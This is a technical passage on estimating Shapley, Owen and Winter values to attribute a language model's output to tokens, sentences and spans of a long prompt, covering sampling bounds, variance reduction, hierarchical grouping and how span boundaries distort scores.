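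Maleki and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to derive a bound that depends on the variance, T ≥ σ²/(δε²). For a single token with σ = 0.1, it requires 80 passes, compared with about 3,000 under Hoeffding's inequality. For 1,000 tokens at once, it requires 80,000, because dividing δ by 1,000 multiplies T by 1,000, whereas in Hoeffding's bound it only adds to a logarithm. The Chebyshev bound is therefore better than Hoeffding's for checking one suspicious clause but worse for scoring a whole document.

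However, an error of 0.05 is too large when 1,000 tokens share a total of 1, because it is fifty times the average score. Reducing ε to 0.001 would raise T to about 21 million. The bound also covers only the error from sampling permutations. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same estimator to find stored memories that mislead an AI agent, states that its version of the bound applies to v as measured. If v(S) comes from one random answer that happens to be unusual, more permutations won't correct it.

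### Fifty permutations for ten passages

*Shapley Context Pruning* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer permutations than the bound requires. Its system decides which retrieved sentences or paragraphs to keep in a prompt by estimating the Shapley value of each passage and discarding those with the lowest values. For about ten passages, it uses 50 permutations.

To afford even this many, they don't call a language model to evaluate each coalition. They train a network of about 3 million parameters to predict how useful a set of passages is for answering the question. Their error theorem therefore has two parts. If both the network's value function and the true one lie between 0 and B, and they never differ by more than ε′ on any coalition, then with probability at least 1 − δ every estimate based on M permutations is within

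B · √(2 · ln(2n/δ)/M) + 2ε′

of the true Shapley value. The first part is Hoeffding's bound solved for the error. The second follows from linearity: the error in a passage's Shapley value is the Shapley value of the network's error, and each change in that error is the difference between two numbers no larger than ε′. More permutations reduce only the first part.

With B = 1, n = 10, δ = 0.05 and M = 50, the first part is 0.49. The ten scores add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 0.1, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing at the setting Chen and colleagues chose. Their second theorem is about whether the top K passages are correctly identified, which depends on the gap between the K-th score and the next. For a gap of 0.1 and a perfect network, it requires about 4,800 permutations.

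With 50 permutations, the system still ranked a sentence that supports the answer above an irrelevant one in about 95% of pairs on two of five datasets, and in 77% to 93% on the other three. But the correct ranking here comes from human labels, and the network was trained on such labels. A good result therefore shows that the scores are useful for pruning, but is little evidence that they are close to the exact Shapley values. In another test, the share of supporting sentences that survived pruning rose with the number of permutations, and it overtook leave-one-out only at about 400. Chen and colleagues recommend more than 50. For exactly ten passages, enumerating all 1,024 coalitions would take little more than twice the computation of 50 permutations and leave no sampling error.

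### Sampling coalitions instead of orders

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, gets Shapley values from a regression. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, describe how it works on text. The program draws random coalitions, calls the model on each, and looks for one score per token such that

v(S) ≈ v(∅) + the sum of φᵢ over the tokens in S.

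It chooses the scores that minimize the squared error of this approximation, on condition that all n scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). The probability of drawing a particular coalition of s tokens is proportional to

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. If the regression includes every coalition with these weights, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. The fit itself needn't be good. In the three-clue game the best scores are 1/3 each, which predict 1/3 for a single clue and 2/3 for a pair, when the true values are 0 and 1.

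The weights make very small and very large coalitions the most likely to be drawn. With 1,000 tokens, the program draws coalitions of one token and coalitions of 999 tokens each about 250 times as often as coalitions of 500. Many of the calls therefore use a text that is almost empty or almost complete.

Every call in KernelSHAP contributes to every token's score, and the calls can run in parallel. Permutation sampling can also run in parallel, because drawing an order determines all n coalitions and the program can submit them together. Yang and colleagues contrast KernelSHAP with permutation sampling, which they describe as sequential. Common software does run it that way.

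In KernelSHAP, a sample is one coalition, and so one model call, whereas in permutation sampling it is a whole permutation of n tokens. On restaurant reviews, Yang and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per review for 200 KernelSHAP samples and 184 seconds for 25 permutation samples. With fewer than n − 1 coalitions, KernelSHAP's regression has more unknown scores than equations, so many different sets of scores fit equally well. Yang and colleagues found that the top-ranked tokens often had little overlap between runs that differed only in their random seed.

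TokenSHAP also samples coalitions, but without a regression. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, call the model on every prompt that lacks exactly one token, plus a random selection of other coalitions. Their v(S) is the similarity between the new answer and the original, based on the words they share, with more weight on rare words. A token's score is the average v of the coalitions that contain it minus the average v of those that don't, followed by a normalization. (As printed, their algorithm caps the number of prompts at n, which leaves no room for the random ones. Their experiments do include random coalitions, so this is probably a misprint.)

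Despite the name, these scores are not estimates of Shapley values. If the program used every coalition once, it would weight them equally, and the result before normalization would be the *Banzhaf value*, another measure of power in voting games. In Narahari's game, where a coalition earns 300 if it contains player 1 and at least one other, the Banzhaf values are 225, 75 and 75, while the Shapley values are 200, 50 and 50. Only the Shapley values add up to the 300 that the three players earn together.

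The prompts that lack a single token add a larger distortion. Suppose the model's answer to a 100-token text survives the removal of any one token but not of half of them, and the program adds 100 random coalitions of about 50 tokens. A token with no effect is present in 99 of the 100 nearly complete prompts and in about 50 of the random ones. The answer therefore survives in 99/149 (0.66) of the prompts with the token and 1/51 (0.02) of those without it. The token's score before normalization is the difference, 0.64, when it should be 0. Other tokens' scores are raised by much the same amount, so their ranking may be preserved, but the size of a score means little.

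Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. Randomly assigned scores, which should show no difference, produced a gap of 0.017, so the result is weak evidence for the method. In a comparison with exact Shapley values, random coalitions improved on the one-token-missing prompts only when the program sampled at least 40% of all coalitions, which is impossible for a text of even 50 tokens.

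### Getting more from each pass

Since the error is σ/√T, one can reduce σ instead of raising T. The simplest method is *antithetic sampling*, which follows each order with its reverse. If ρ is the correlation between a token's changes in the two orders, the variance of the estimate becomes

(σ²/T) · (1 + ρ),

where T counts both orders of each pair. A negative correlation therefore saves passes. Suppose a document states a fact twice and the model needs it once. Whichever statement enters first gets all the credit, and in the reverse order the other one does. Every pair of passes gives each statement exactly 1/2, so ρ is −1 and the error is zero.

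The same holds whenever players interact only in pairs, because player i comes before player j in exactly one of the two orders. In Deng and Papadimitriou's highway game, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley value of every city. If a document states the fact three times, ρ is −1/2 and antithetic sampling halves the variance. But in the three-clue game, the clue that enters second also enters second in the reverse order, so the second pass adds no information. There ρ is 1, and the variance is twice that of ordinary sampling for the same number of calls.

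Mitchell and colleagues compared antithetic sampling with other established methods on decision-tree models for six tables of data with 8 to 107 features, where they could compute the exact values. Antithetic sampling was the most accurate in every experiment. It also needs no settings and only one extra line of code, which makes it a sensible default. Luo and colleagues use 50 to 150 antithetic pairs in their GPU measurements, for groups of 16 to 256 requests.

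*Stratification* divides the possible changes into groups and samples each group separately, so the number of samples from each group is fixed instead of random. For Shapley values, the groups are usually the positions at which a token can enter. In the three-clue game, a clue always adds 0 in first place, 1 in second and 0 in third, so one sample per position gives exactly 1/3. For a fact stated twice in a long text, stratification reduces the variance by about a third, which is less than antithetic pairs do, because the position alone doesn't determine whether the other statement is already present.

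Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, improve the method by allocating the samples to reduce the variance as much as possible. They report gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case. This version is hard to use on long texts because n tokens and n positions make n² groups. Mitchell and colleagues needed at least 2n² samples for it and had to leave it out for their two largest tables, which have 90 and 107 features. For 1,000 tokens, the minimum would be 2 million recorded changes, the number provided by 2,000 ordinary passes.

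They also propose choosing orders that differ from one another as much as possible. Their most practical version converts a set of perpendicular directions, and their opposites, into 2(n − 1) orders. It was more accurate than antithetic sampling in all their evaluations. But a full set for 1,000 tokens takes 1,998 passes, and they avoided language tasks because those have so many features. The method looks better suited to a few dozen sentences than to single tokens.

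A *control variate* is a second, cheaper game w whose Shapley values are already known. The program records the changes in both games along the same orders and samples only the difference:

φᵢ(v) ≈ φᵢ(w) + the average over T orders of [change in v − change in w].

The estimate stays unbiased however poorly w approximates v, because the expected change in w is φᵢ(w), so the two terms cancel on average. If the changes in v and w have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a fifth, but one below 0.5 increases it. Luo and colleagues use their energy formula as w when requests arrive at different times. On a single machine, this needs far fewer permutations than direct sampling. The method helped little when they spread the requests over several machines, because removing one request could send others to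 a different machine, and the formula no longer matched the true changes.

For text, the hard part is finding a good w. A w that adds up a fixed score per token removes no variance, because each token changes it by the same amount in every order. A w with only pairwise interactions adds nothing to antithetic sampling, which already removes all the variance from those interactions. A smaller language model might work. At the listed prices, 100 passes with Fable 5.2 cost as much as 8,000 with Haiku 5.5, which would be enough to estimate the smaller model's Shapley values fairly well. The two models would also need to respond similarly to missing tokens. This would have to be measured for each text, but running both models on the same few dozen subsets of tokens would give a first estimate of the correlation.

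None of these methods makes a single pass cheaper. One pass over 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 calls that read 5 billion tokens in total, which costs $40,000 at Fable 5.2's standard rate. An antithetic pair costs twice that. Lowering this cost requires fewer players.

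## Sampling permutations over a hierarchy of spans

A *span* is a group of neighbouring tokens, such as a phrase, a sentence or a passage, that a program can treat as one player. A text of 1,000 tokens might have 50 sentences, and a pass that adds whole sentences takes 50 model calls instead of 1,000. But it scores only the sentences. To get token scores that are consistent with the sentence scores, the program has to draw its random orders in two stages:

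1. Shuffle the spans.
2. Shuffle the tokens inside each span.

The rest is the same as in flat sampling, except that a span's tokens always enter consecutively. A token's average change over all such orders is its *Owen value*, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977 in *Values of games with a priori unions*. The unions are groups of players who agree in advance to bargain together. In a text, the spans serve as the unions.

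Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, counts the orders that remain. The k spans can be ordered in k! ways, and the tokens within a span of length t in t! ways, so the total is the product of k! and the t! of every span. For 50 spans of 20 tokens, that is about 6 × 10⁹⁸³ orders, a tiny fraction of the 4.0 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ orders of 1,000 separate tokens.

The estimate is unbiased for the Owen value because each order is drawn at random from the orders that the Owen value averages over. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) proves for a similar sampler that the error shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples, as in flat sampling. But the Owen value is a different quantity from the token-level Shapley value, so more passes will not make the estimate converge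 to the Shapley value.

### Three clues in two sentences

Suppose clues a and b are in one sentence and clue c is in another. Any two clues are still enough for the right answer. Four of the six orders keep a and b together:

| Order of entry | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

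Without the grouping, each clue scored 1/3. Clue c gets credit only when it enters second, which happens in the orders a, c, b and b, c, a. Both orders split the first sentence. In the other orders, c enters either first, when one clue is too few, or last, when the other two are already enough.

Casajus (2006), in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*, uses the same game and finds the result intuitive, since the two grouped players can produce everything by themselves and bargain as one. That reasoning makes sense for people who have formed an alliance, but it is harder to accept for a text, where c is as informative as a or b and loses its credit because a full stop separates it from them. If b and c shared a sentence instead, a would get zero credit.

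Larger groups can have the same problem. In the artificial text of 1,000 tokens, the model answers correctly as soon as more than half of the tokens are present. If a boundary divides the text into spans of 501 and 499 tokens, adding the larger span always makes the answer correct. Its tokens get 1/501 each and the other 499 get nothing, although every token has a Shapley value of 0.001. With 50 equal spans, every token gets the correct value.

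### The formula for two levels

Suppose the text has m spans and token i belongs to span Tⱼ, which has t tokens. Let H be a set of other spans, Q_H all the tokens in those spans, and S a set of tokens from Tⱼ that leaves out i. The Owen value of i is

Owᵢ = Σ_H Σ_S [1/(m · C(m − 1, |H|))] · [1/(t · C(t − 1, |S|))] · [v(Q_H ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q_H ∪ S)].

As before, C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The first weight is the probability that exactly the spans in H come before Tⱼ, and the second is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i within Tⱼ. Both are Shapley weights in a different notation, because 1/(n · C(n − 1, s)) equals s! · (n − s − 1)!/n!.

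Rashid and colleagues work through an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. Player 1 has eight comparisons:

| Other groups present | Weight without player 2 | Weight with player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {6} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Both | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The weights add up to 1. Computing the ordinary Shapley value of player 1 would take 32 comparisons, including many with only part of {3, 4, 5}.

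Anyone implementing the formula should check that the binomial coefficients are in the denominator. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) prints them in the numerator for both the Owen value and the Shapley value. With three players, its Shapley weights add up to 2 instead of 1.

### Dividing a span's score among its tokens

In a grouped order, the changes that a span's tokens cause add up to v just after the span minus v just before it, which is what the span would add as a single player. Owen values average these changes over all grouped orders, so the Owen values of a span's tokens add up to the span's Shapley value in the game whose players are the spans. In the example, the sentence with a and b adds 1 whether it enters before or after c, so its Shapley value is 1, the sum of the Owen values of a and b (1/2 each). The token-level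 Shapley values of a and b add up to only 2/3.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (Sussek and Heindorf, 2026) explains models of networks that change over time, where each event, such as an edit to a web page, has several features. It uses Owen values so that the feature scores add up to the event's score, which ordinary Shapley values of the features don't guarantee. For a long text, the same property lets someone score the sentences first and then divide one sentence's score among its words. If the two stages use separate random samples, the sums match only approximately, because of sampling error.

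Sussek and Heindorf also use a "two-step" form of Owen's 1995 value. The players are the members of a single span, and the value of a subset is the Shapley value the span would have if it contained only those members. To estimate these values, they draw k random coalitions of the other spans and l subsets of the chosen span's members, then run the model on every combination. This takes k · l calls, plus k calls with the span left out. With 50 coalitions and 100 subsets, scoring the inside of one span takes 5,050 calls. That number doesn't depend on the length of the rest of the text, though the model still has to process all of it in each call. KernelSHAP's regression then turns the l subset values into scores for the members.

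A span with a score of zero can still contain tokens with large scores. Suppose one word in a sentence raises v by 1, and another word cancels the increase but has no effect alone, so the sentence as a whole adds nothing. The word that raises v adds 1 if it enters before the other word and 0 if it enters after, so its Owen value is 1/2. The other word's Owen value is −1/2. This example contradicts an axiom that Zhou and colleagues list for the Owen value, that every feature in a group gets zero if the group adds nothing.

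Wiese gives a standard set of axioms, which keeps efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom from the Shapley value but applies symmetry only between tokens in the same span and between whole spans. Tokens in different spans can therefore get different scores even if they add the same amount to every coalition, as a and c do in the example with the regrouped clues.

### When the two values agree

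The Owen value equals the token-level Shapley value if v is *additive across spans*, which means that v(S) − v(∅) is a sum of one term per span, and each term depends only on which of that span's tokens are in S. A token's marginal contribution then doesn't depend on the other spans, so keeping each span's tokens together makes no difference. The values also agree if the whole text is one span or if every token is its own span, because all orders are then allowed.

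They can agree in other cases too. *Values for level structures with polynomial-time algorithms, relevant coalition functions* (Besner, 2020) gives formulas for both values in terms of *dividends*. The dividend of a set of players is the part of its value that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. In the three-clue game, a single clue has a dividend of 0 and each pair has a dividend of 1. The pairs' dividends add up to 3, but all three clues together are worth 1, so the full set has a dividend of −2.

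The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of the set. The Owen value divides it equally among the spans that the set touches, then divides each span's part equally among the members there. For a pair, both rules give each clue 1/2, whether or not the pair shares a sentence. The dividend of −2 makes the difference:

| | From its two pairs | From the full set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
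| Shapley value, each clue | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| Owen value, a or b | 1 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value, c | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If tokens interact only in pairs, the Owen value equals the Shapley value for any choice of spans. The two values can differ only when three or more tokens interact and the spans contain unequal numbers of them. A fact that a document states twice, in different sentences, gets the same scores under both values.

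Wiese varies the game so that a pair is worth α instead of 1. The Owen values are then (1 + α)/4 for a and b and (1 − α)/2 for c. They equal the Shapley values only when α is 1/3, which is also when the dividend of the full set, 1 − 3α, is zero.

With α = 0, the model needs all three clues, and the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Wiese says of games like this, "Breaking off pays." Suppose a question about subletting needs the lease's definition, ban and exception. If they are in three separate spans, each gets 1/3 of the credit. If the definition and the ban share a span, the exception gets half, although the answer depends equally on all three.

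One way to remove the effect of the boundaries is to average over different groupings. Wiese cites a theorem by Casajus that the average Owen value equals the Shapley value if the groupings are random and no player is more likely than another to have a particular place in them. In the three-clue game, the three ways of pairing two clues give clue a scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which average to 1/3, its Shapley value. But spans consist of neighbouring tokens, so a and c can't be paired if b lies between them. Averaging over the other two groupings gives a, b and c scores of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Moving the boundaries at random therefore makes the scores less dependent on any one boundary, but doesn't recover the Shapley values.

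### Whole sentences around the token

The main reason to prefer the Owen value for a long text is that the prompts are more natural. A flat order adds each word to a random scattering of words from every sentence, while a grouped order adds it to a prompt where every sentence but the word's own is either complete or absent. The grouped score of "not" in a lease therefore measures its effect among intact clauses, which is closer to how the model used it in the original text.

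The improvement is limited. The sentence that contains "not" still appears in fragments such as "The may sublet flat written", and a complete sentence that begins with, for example, "This" can lose its meaning when the sentence before it is missing. Longer spans preserve more of these connections, but they also leave more tokens in fragments at once when the program adds a span's tokens one at a time.

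Kotsiopoulos and colleagues argue that, for tabular data, scores for groups of features are more stable than scores for individual features across different models trained on the same data. Their argument assumes that the groups are statistically independent. It gives little support for scoring spans of text, because sentences in a document depend on one another.

Zhou and colleagues argue that the ordinary Shapley calculation separates features that belong together, such as the pixels of one object. On photographs with known object outlines, their Owen-based scores matched the outlines better than ordinary SHAP scores (0.34 against 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). Ordinary SHAP did better on a measure based on bounding boxes (0.61 against 0.47). Both measures compare the scores with the object's location, but a model may rely on the background instead.

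The more natural prompts justify using Owen values for long texts, as long as the spans are reported with the scores. Without the spans, a reader can't tell whether a score of zero means that a token had no effect or that a neighbouring span was sufficient without it.

### More than two levels

A *hierarchy* divides the text repeatedly, for example into documents, then sentences, then words. To draw an order, the program shuffles the documents, then the sentences inside each document, then the words inside each sentence. Owen suggested this extension in 1977, and Winter developed it in 1989 in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation*. It is now called the *Winter value*. *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (Chi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes its rule that the members of every group, at every level, must appear in an unbroken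 sequence.

Rashid and colleagues write the multi-level value as a recursion. Let T be a group with m parts, let Tⱼ be the part that contains token i, and let Q be the set of tokens already present from outside T. Then

Ωᵢ(Q, T) = Σ_U [1/(m · C(m − 1, |U|))] · Ωᵢ(Q ∪ U, Tⱼ),

summed over all sets U of the other parts, where Q ∪ U includes all the tokens in those parts. The calculation starts with an empty Q and the whole text as T, and moves down one level at a time. If it reaches a group with no further divisions, each of the group's tokens gets an equal share of v(Q ∪ T) − v(Q).

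Their example has eight players. One half of the hierarchy contains {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the other contains {5, 6}, {7} and {8}. When player 1 is added, the second half, {3, 4} and player 2 are each either completely present or absent. Player 1's value therefore uses eight comparisons, each weighted 1/8, instead of the 128 in the ordinary Shapley value. The divisions within the second half don't affect player 1's value. Of the 40,320 orders of eight players, 192 respect this hierarchy.

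The scores still add up at every level, which Besner calls the "level game property". The word scores in a sentence sum to the sentence's score, and the sentence scores in a document sum to the document's score.

The SHAP software already had a tool for games with nested groups, Partition Explainer, when *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* stated in 2022 that machine-learning research had yet to take up such games. Rashid and colleagues date the tool to 2020 and credit it with applying the idea to images. For text, Enouen and colleagues note that earlier hierarchical methods handled only divisions into two parts. Their method uses documents, sentences and words as levels, and moves to the next level only within high-scoring parts.

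### Where the saving comes from

Adding a whole span in one step reduces the number of calls. With p spans as players, a pass takes about p calls instead of n. Keeping a span's tokens together in the order doesn't reduce the calls if the program still adds every token singly, because the pass still goes through n coalitions with the same sizes as in a flat order.

For a text of 1,000 tokens in 50 equal spans, with deletion and no caching, the three ways of sampling compare as follows:

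| | Flat, single tokens | Grouped, single tokens | Whole spans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per pass | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Input tokens per pass | 500,500 | 500,500 | 25,500 |
| Cost of 100 passes with Fable 5.2 | $400 | $400 | $20 |
| Passes for an error of at most 0.05 | 8,500 | 8,500 | 6,100 |
| Calls for that error | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | 300,000 |

The last two rows use the Hoeffding bound of Maleki and colleagues with the same settings as before. The logarithmic term in the bound, ln(2n/δ), falls from 10.6 for 1,000 tokens to 7.6 for 50 spans. The bound on the number of calls falls by a factor of about 28, which is the product of a factor of 20 from fewer calls per pass and a factor of 1.4 from the smaller logarithm.

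The saving depends on the number of spans, not their length. A text of 100,000 tokens also needs only 50 calls per pass if it is divided into 50 spans of 2,000 tokens. At Fable 5.2's standard rate, 100 passes would cost about $2,000, compared with $4 million for scoring single tokens. The 50 scores are coarser, however, because each covers a passage of several pages.

Scoring spans instead of tokens can also allow a larger error. In the text where the answer changes once more than half of the tokens are present, each of 50 equal spans has a score of 0.02, compared with 0.001 for a token. Reducing the standard error to one tenth of the score takes about 4,900 passes for the spans and 100,000 for the tokens. Grouped orders that add tokens one at a time still require 100,000 passes, because each token changes the answer in one order out of a thousand.

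A program can also mix spans and tokens as players in one pass. If it opens one span of 20 tokens and adds the other 49 spans whole, the pass takes 69 calls. If it needs scores only for the tokens in the open span, it can skip the calls for the other spans and make 21, one just before the open span enters and one after each of its tokens. The program can therefore score the words of an important sentence without scoring the words of every other sentence.

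Grouping can also reduce the variance σ² of a token's changes, since the rest of the text varies in fewer ways, but it doesn't always. In the three-clue game, each clue's variance is 2/9 without grouping. With grouping, it falls to zero for c but rises to 1/4 for a and b, each of which now adds 1 in half of the permutations. The program then needs an eighth more passes to reach the same standard error for a and b. On a real text, the effect of grouping should be measured from the recorded changes, and an estimate of the compute needed shouldn't assume that the variance will fall.

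### Exact Owen values

The Owen value involves fewer coalitions than the Shapley value, but with two levels, an exact calculation usually still takes too much computation. Kotsiopoulos and colleagues give the complexity for one player as on the order of 2 raised to the sum of the number of groups and the size of the player's group. In their example of 200 features in 30 groups, the factor for the groups alone is about a billion. For a text of 50 sentences with 20 tokens each, the exact value for one token requires 2⁴⁹ · 2¹⁹ comparisons, or about 3 × 10²⁰.

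Using more levels with fewer parts each sharply reduces the number of evaluations. Zhou and colleagues consider 50 features split into two halves, each with five groups of five features (2 × 5 × 5). They count 2²⁺⁵⁺⁵ = 4,096 evaluations, compared with 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for the ordinary Shapley value.

A direct count gives different figures. For one feature, the other half can be present or absent (2 possibilities), the four other groups in its half can be combined in 16 ways, and so can the four other features in its group. That makes 512 comparisons, each between two coalitions, or 1,024 calls. All 50 features take at most 10,240 calls, because each of the ten groups has 32 combinations of the other half and the other groups around it, and 32 subsets of features inside it. Some of these coalitions are the same, so a program that stores its results needs 9,724 calls.

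The figure of 4,096 is therefore four times too high for one feature and less than half the number needed for all 50. The error is harmless here but grows as the hierarchy gets larger. For 1,000 features in a 10 × 10 × 10 hierarchy, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives about 1.1 billion evaluations, while the direct count for all features is about 27 billion.

In a binary hierarchy, every group has two parts. Rashid and colleagues show that the recursion then becomes very simple. If T consists of T₁ and T₂, and token i is in T₁, then

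Ωᵢ(Q, T) = ½ · Ωᵢ(Q, T₁) + ½ · Ωᵢ(Q ∪ T₂, T₁).

At each level, the other half is either entirely absent or entirely present, with equal probability. After d levels, a token has 2ᵈ comparisons, each with weight 1/2ᵈ.

To count the calls for all tokens, suppose the program already has v(Q) and v(Q ∪ T) and now divides T. It needs two new calls, for Q ∪ T₁ and Q ∪ T₂. Four smaller problems remain, because each half has to be divided once with the other half absent and once with it present. If a(d) is the number of calls for d levels, then

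a(d) = 4 · a(d − 1) + 2, with a(0) = 0,

which gives a(d) = 2 · (4ᵈ − 1)/3. (Rashid and colleagues print d − 1 in the exponent of their solution, which would make the number about a quarter as large.) The number of calls is therefore of the order of 4ᵈ. A balanced hierarchy over n tokens has d = log₂ n levels, so 4ᵈ is n².

For 1,024 tokens, n² is 1.05 million, the same as the number of coalitions of only 20 players with no hierarchy. The exact count is 699,050 calls, plus one each for the empty and the full prompt, which take about two hours at 100 calls a second. The same number of calls would allow about 680 passes of flat sampling, which would leave a sampling error in every score. The binary calculation has no sampling error, but it gives the Winter values of one particular hierarchy.

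Those values depend heavily on where the divisions fall. A binary hierarchy must split any three tokens into a pair and a single token, so a three-way interaction never gives all three equal credit. If any two of three clues suffice, one of them always gets zero, wherever they are in the text. If all three are necessary, one gets 1/2 and the others get 1/4 each.

Dividing each group into four parts makes equal treatment possible, because three clues can fall into three different parts of the same group. It also requires more calls, since each division takes 14 new ones and leaves 32 smaller problems. The total is about 15 million calls for 1,024 tokens.

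Besner proves more generally that the calculation takes polynomial time if the number of parts in each group has a fixed limit and every division produces at least two parts. Polynomial time can still be too long: a text of 131,072 tokens has 17 binary levels and would need about 11.5 billion calls, each reading 65,536 tokens on average. Exact scores for a text this long are practical only if the program leaves most of the spans undivided.

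## Choosing the spans

Owen values, the averages over orders that keep each span together, are defined for any division of a text into spans. The choice of division affects both the scores and the number of model calls needed. The boundaries can come from the text's layout, its grammar, a fixed length or a clustering program.

### Documents, sentences and blocks

Many prompts already have divisions, such as retrieved documents, paragraphs or the turns of a chat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use paragraphs or documents as the top level where the input has them. These boundaries take no work to find, and removing a whole retrieved document leaves a prompt that the retrieval system could have produced. Chat turns are less independent. A reply can be meaningless without its question, so the two are probably better treated as one span.

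Instructions for AI agents often come in steps. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps of "skill" files, which guide an agent through a task. It doesn't split closely linked fragments if that would leave a step incomplete, and it keeps the file's header in every coalition because the agent needs the header to find and load the skill.

Below paragraphs, the obvious units are sentences and words. Standard software finds both, although abbreviations and numbered clauses can mislead it.

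Fixed-length blocks need no language software and also work on computer code, tables and logs. Their equal size also avoids the distortion that unequal spans caused in the artificial 1,000-token text. But the cuts are made without regard to meaning. If blocks have B tokens and start at an arbitrary point, a cut falls inside a given phrase of w tokens with probability (w − 1)/B, as long as the phrase is no longer than a block. For the three words "may not sublet" and blocks of 20 tokens, that is 10%. Moving each cut to the nearest end of a sentence avoids this but makes the blocks slightly unequal.

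### Phrases from a parse tree

Phrases are useful when a sentence is too coarse and a word too fine. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find them with a *dependency parse*, which links each word to the word it depends on and so turns a sentence into a tree, usually with the main verb at the root. Their method has two stages:

1. Start at the root. If the branch below one of its dependants is within a maximum length, make the branch a phrase. Otherwise, repeat the procedure inside that branch. The root word of each tree or divided branch becomes a phrase by itself.
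2. Merge pieces that are too small. Pieces of the same noun phrase join up, a preposition can join its object, and "and" can join one of the items it links. Another single word that has phrases depending on it can join a phrase that has none. These single-word mergers may not exceed the maximum length.

In "The tenant may not sublet the flat without written consent", a parser would normally make "sublet" the root. With a maximum of three words per phrase, the first stage gives six phrases: "The tenant", "may", "not", "sublet", "the flat" and "without written consent". In the second stage, "sublet" can merge with "may" and "not", which leaves four sensible phrases. But the rules also allow "sublet the flat", and their published description doesn't specify which merger comes first. The word "not" could therefore end up alone, so anyone analysing contracts should add a rule that keeps negations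 with their verbs.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses phrases as the spans in a method for training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, the reward model, gives each finished response a single score, which provides little information about how each word affected it. *SCAR* divides the score among pieces of the response, so the players come from the output instead of the prompt. To compute v(S), the program replaces the absent pieces with blanks and runs the reward model on the result.

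Cao and colleagues use tokens as the players in very short responses and sentences in long ones. For medium-length responses, they choose players using a *constituency tree*, which nests words in phrases and phrases in larger phrases. They group the players into a hierarchy and compute Owen values with the SHAP library. The language model receives each player's value as a reward when it generates the player's last token, so longer players make rewards less frequent.

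One film review begins by calling some scenes "disturbing to sit through". With tokens as players, these four words get scores of −0.5, −0.1, −1.8 and −0.8. The word "sit" gets more than three times the penalty of "disturbing", though it is neutral by itself. Treating the phrase as one player would give it a single score.

Using phrases as players also saved computation. When Cao and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, reward per hour of GPU time was highest with phrases as players, lower with a method that needs little computation and is based on the reward model's attention weights, and lowest with tokens as players. But the comparison shows only one training run per method, and any grouping of tokens reduces the number of players. To credit the grammar, one would need to show that equal-sized blocks do worse than phrases.

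### The tree that SHAP builds

The SHAP library's partition explainer works on a binary tree. According to SHAP's documentation, users can supply their own tree; otherwise, the explainer uses the one built by the *masker*, the component that hides parts of the input. The documentation page for the text masker lists a function for clustering tokens but doesn't explain how it works.

A set of Chinese-language debugging notes on versions 0.39 and 0.40, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, describes the procedure in more detail. Each token starts as its own group. The program rates possible mergers using only the tokens in the two groups, so the model under study has no influence on the tree. It then merges the highest-rated pair and repeats the process until one group remains.

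For the input "What a great movie! if you have no taste.", the program first forms the pairs "what a", "great movie", "if you" and "have no". It later splits the text correctly between the two clauses, but it joins "no" to "have" first, whereas a grammatical parse would join "no" to "taste" first.

In the printed scores, all six tokens of "if you have no taste." get −0.167, so the full stop scores the same as "no". The tool probably reached its limit on model calls, at which point it divides the score of any unsplit span equally among its tokens. Identical scores for neighbouring tokens therefore suggest that the tool scored the span as a whole, and readers can learn little from them about the individual words.

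According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* notebook, the library's exact, permutation and partition explainers all give the same answer with unlimited calls. On text, this holds only if they use the same tree, so more calls can't correct a poor choice of boundaries.

### Separating "not" from its verb

Suppose the question is whether a tenant may sublet, and v runs from −1 for a firm "yes" to 1 for a firm "no". Without the clause "may not sublet", v is 0. It is −1 with only "may sublet", 0 with only "not", and 1 with both.

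If a boundary separates "not" from "may sublet", "may sublet" adds −1 when it enters first and 1 when it enters second, so its score is 0. The score of "not" is 1, the average of 0 and 2. The ban's main verb then looks irrelevant, and a program that divides only high-scoring spans would not divide the span containing it. If both parts are in one span, that span scores 1, and the whole ban is shown to be relevant. Dividing the span would bring back the scores of 0 and 1, so it can be better to leave a negated phrase whole.

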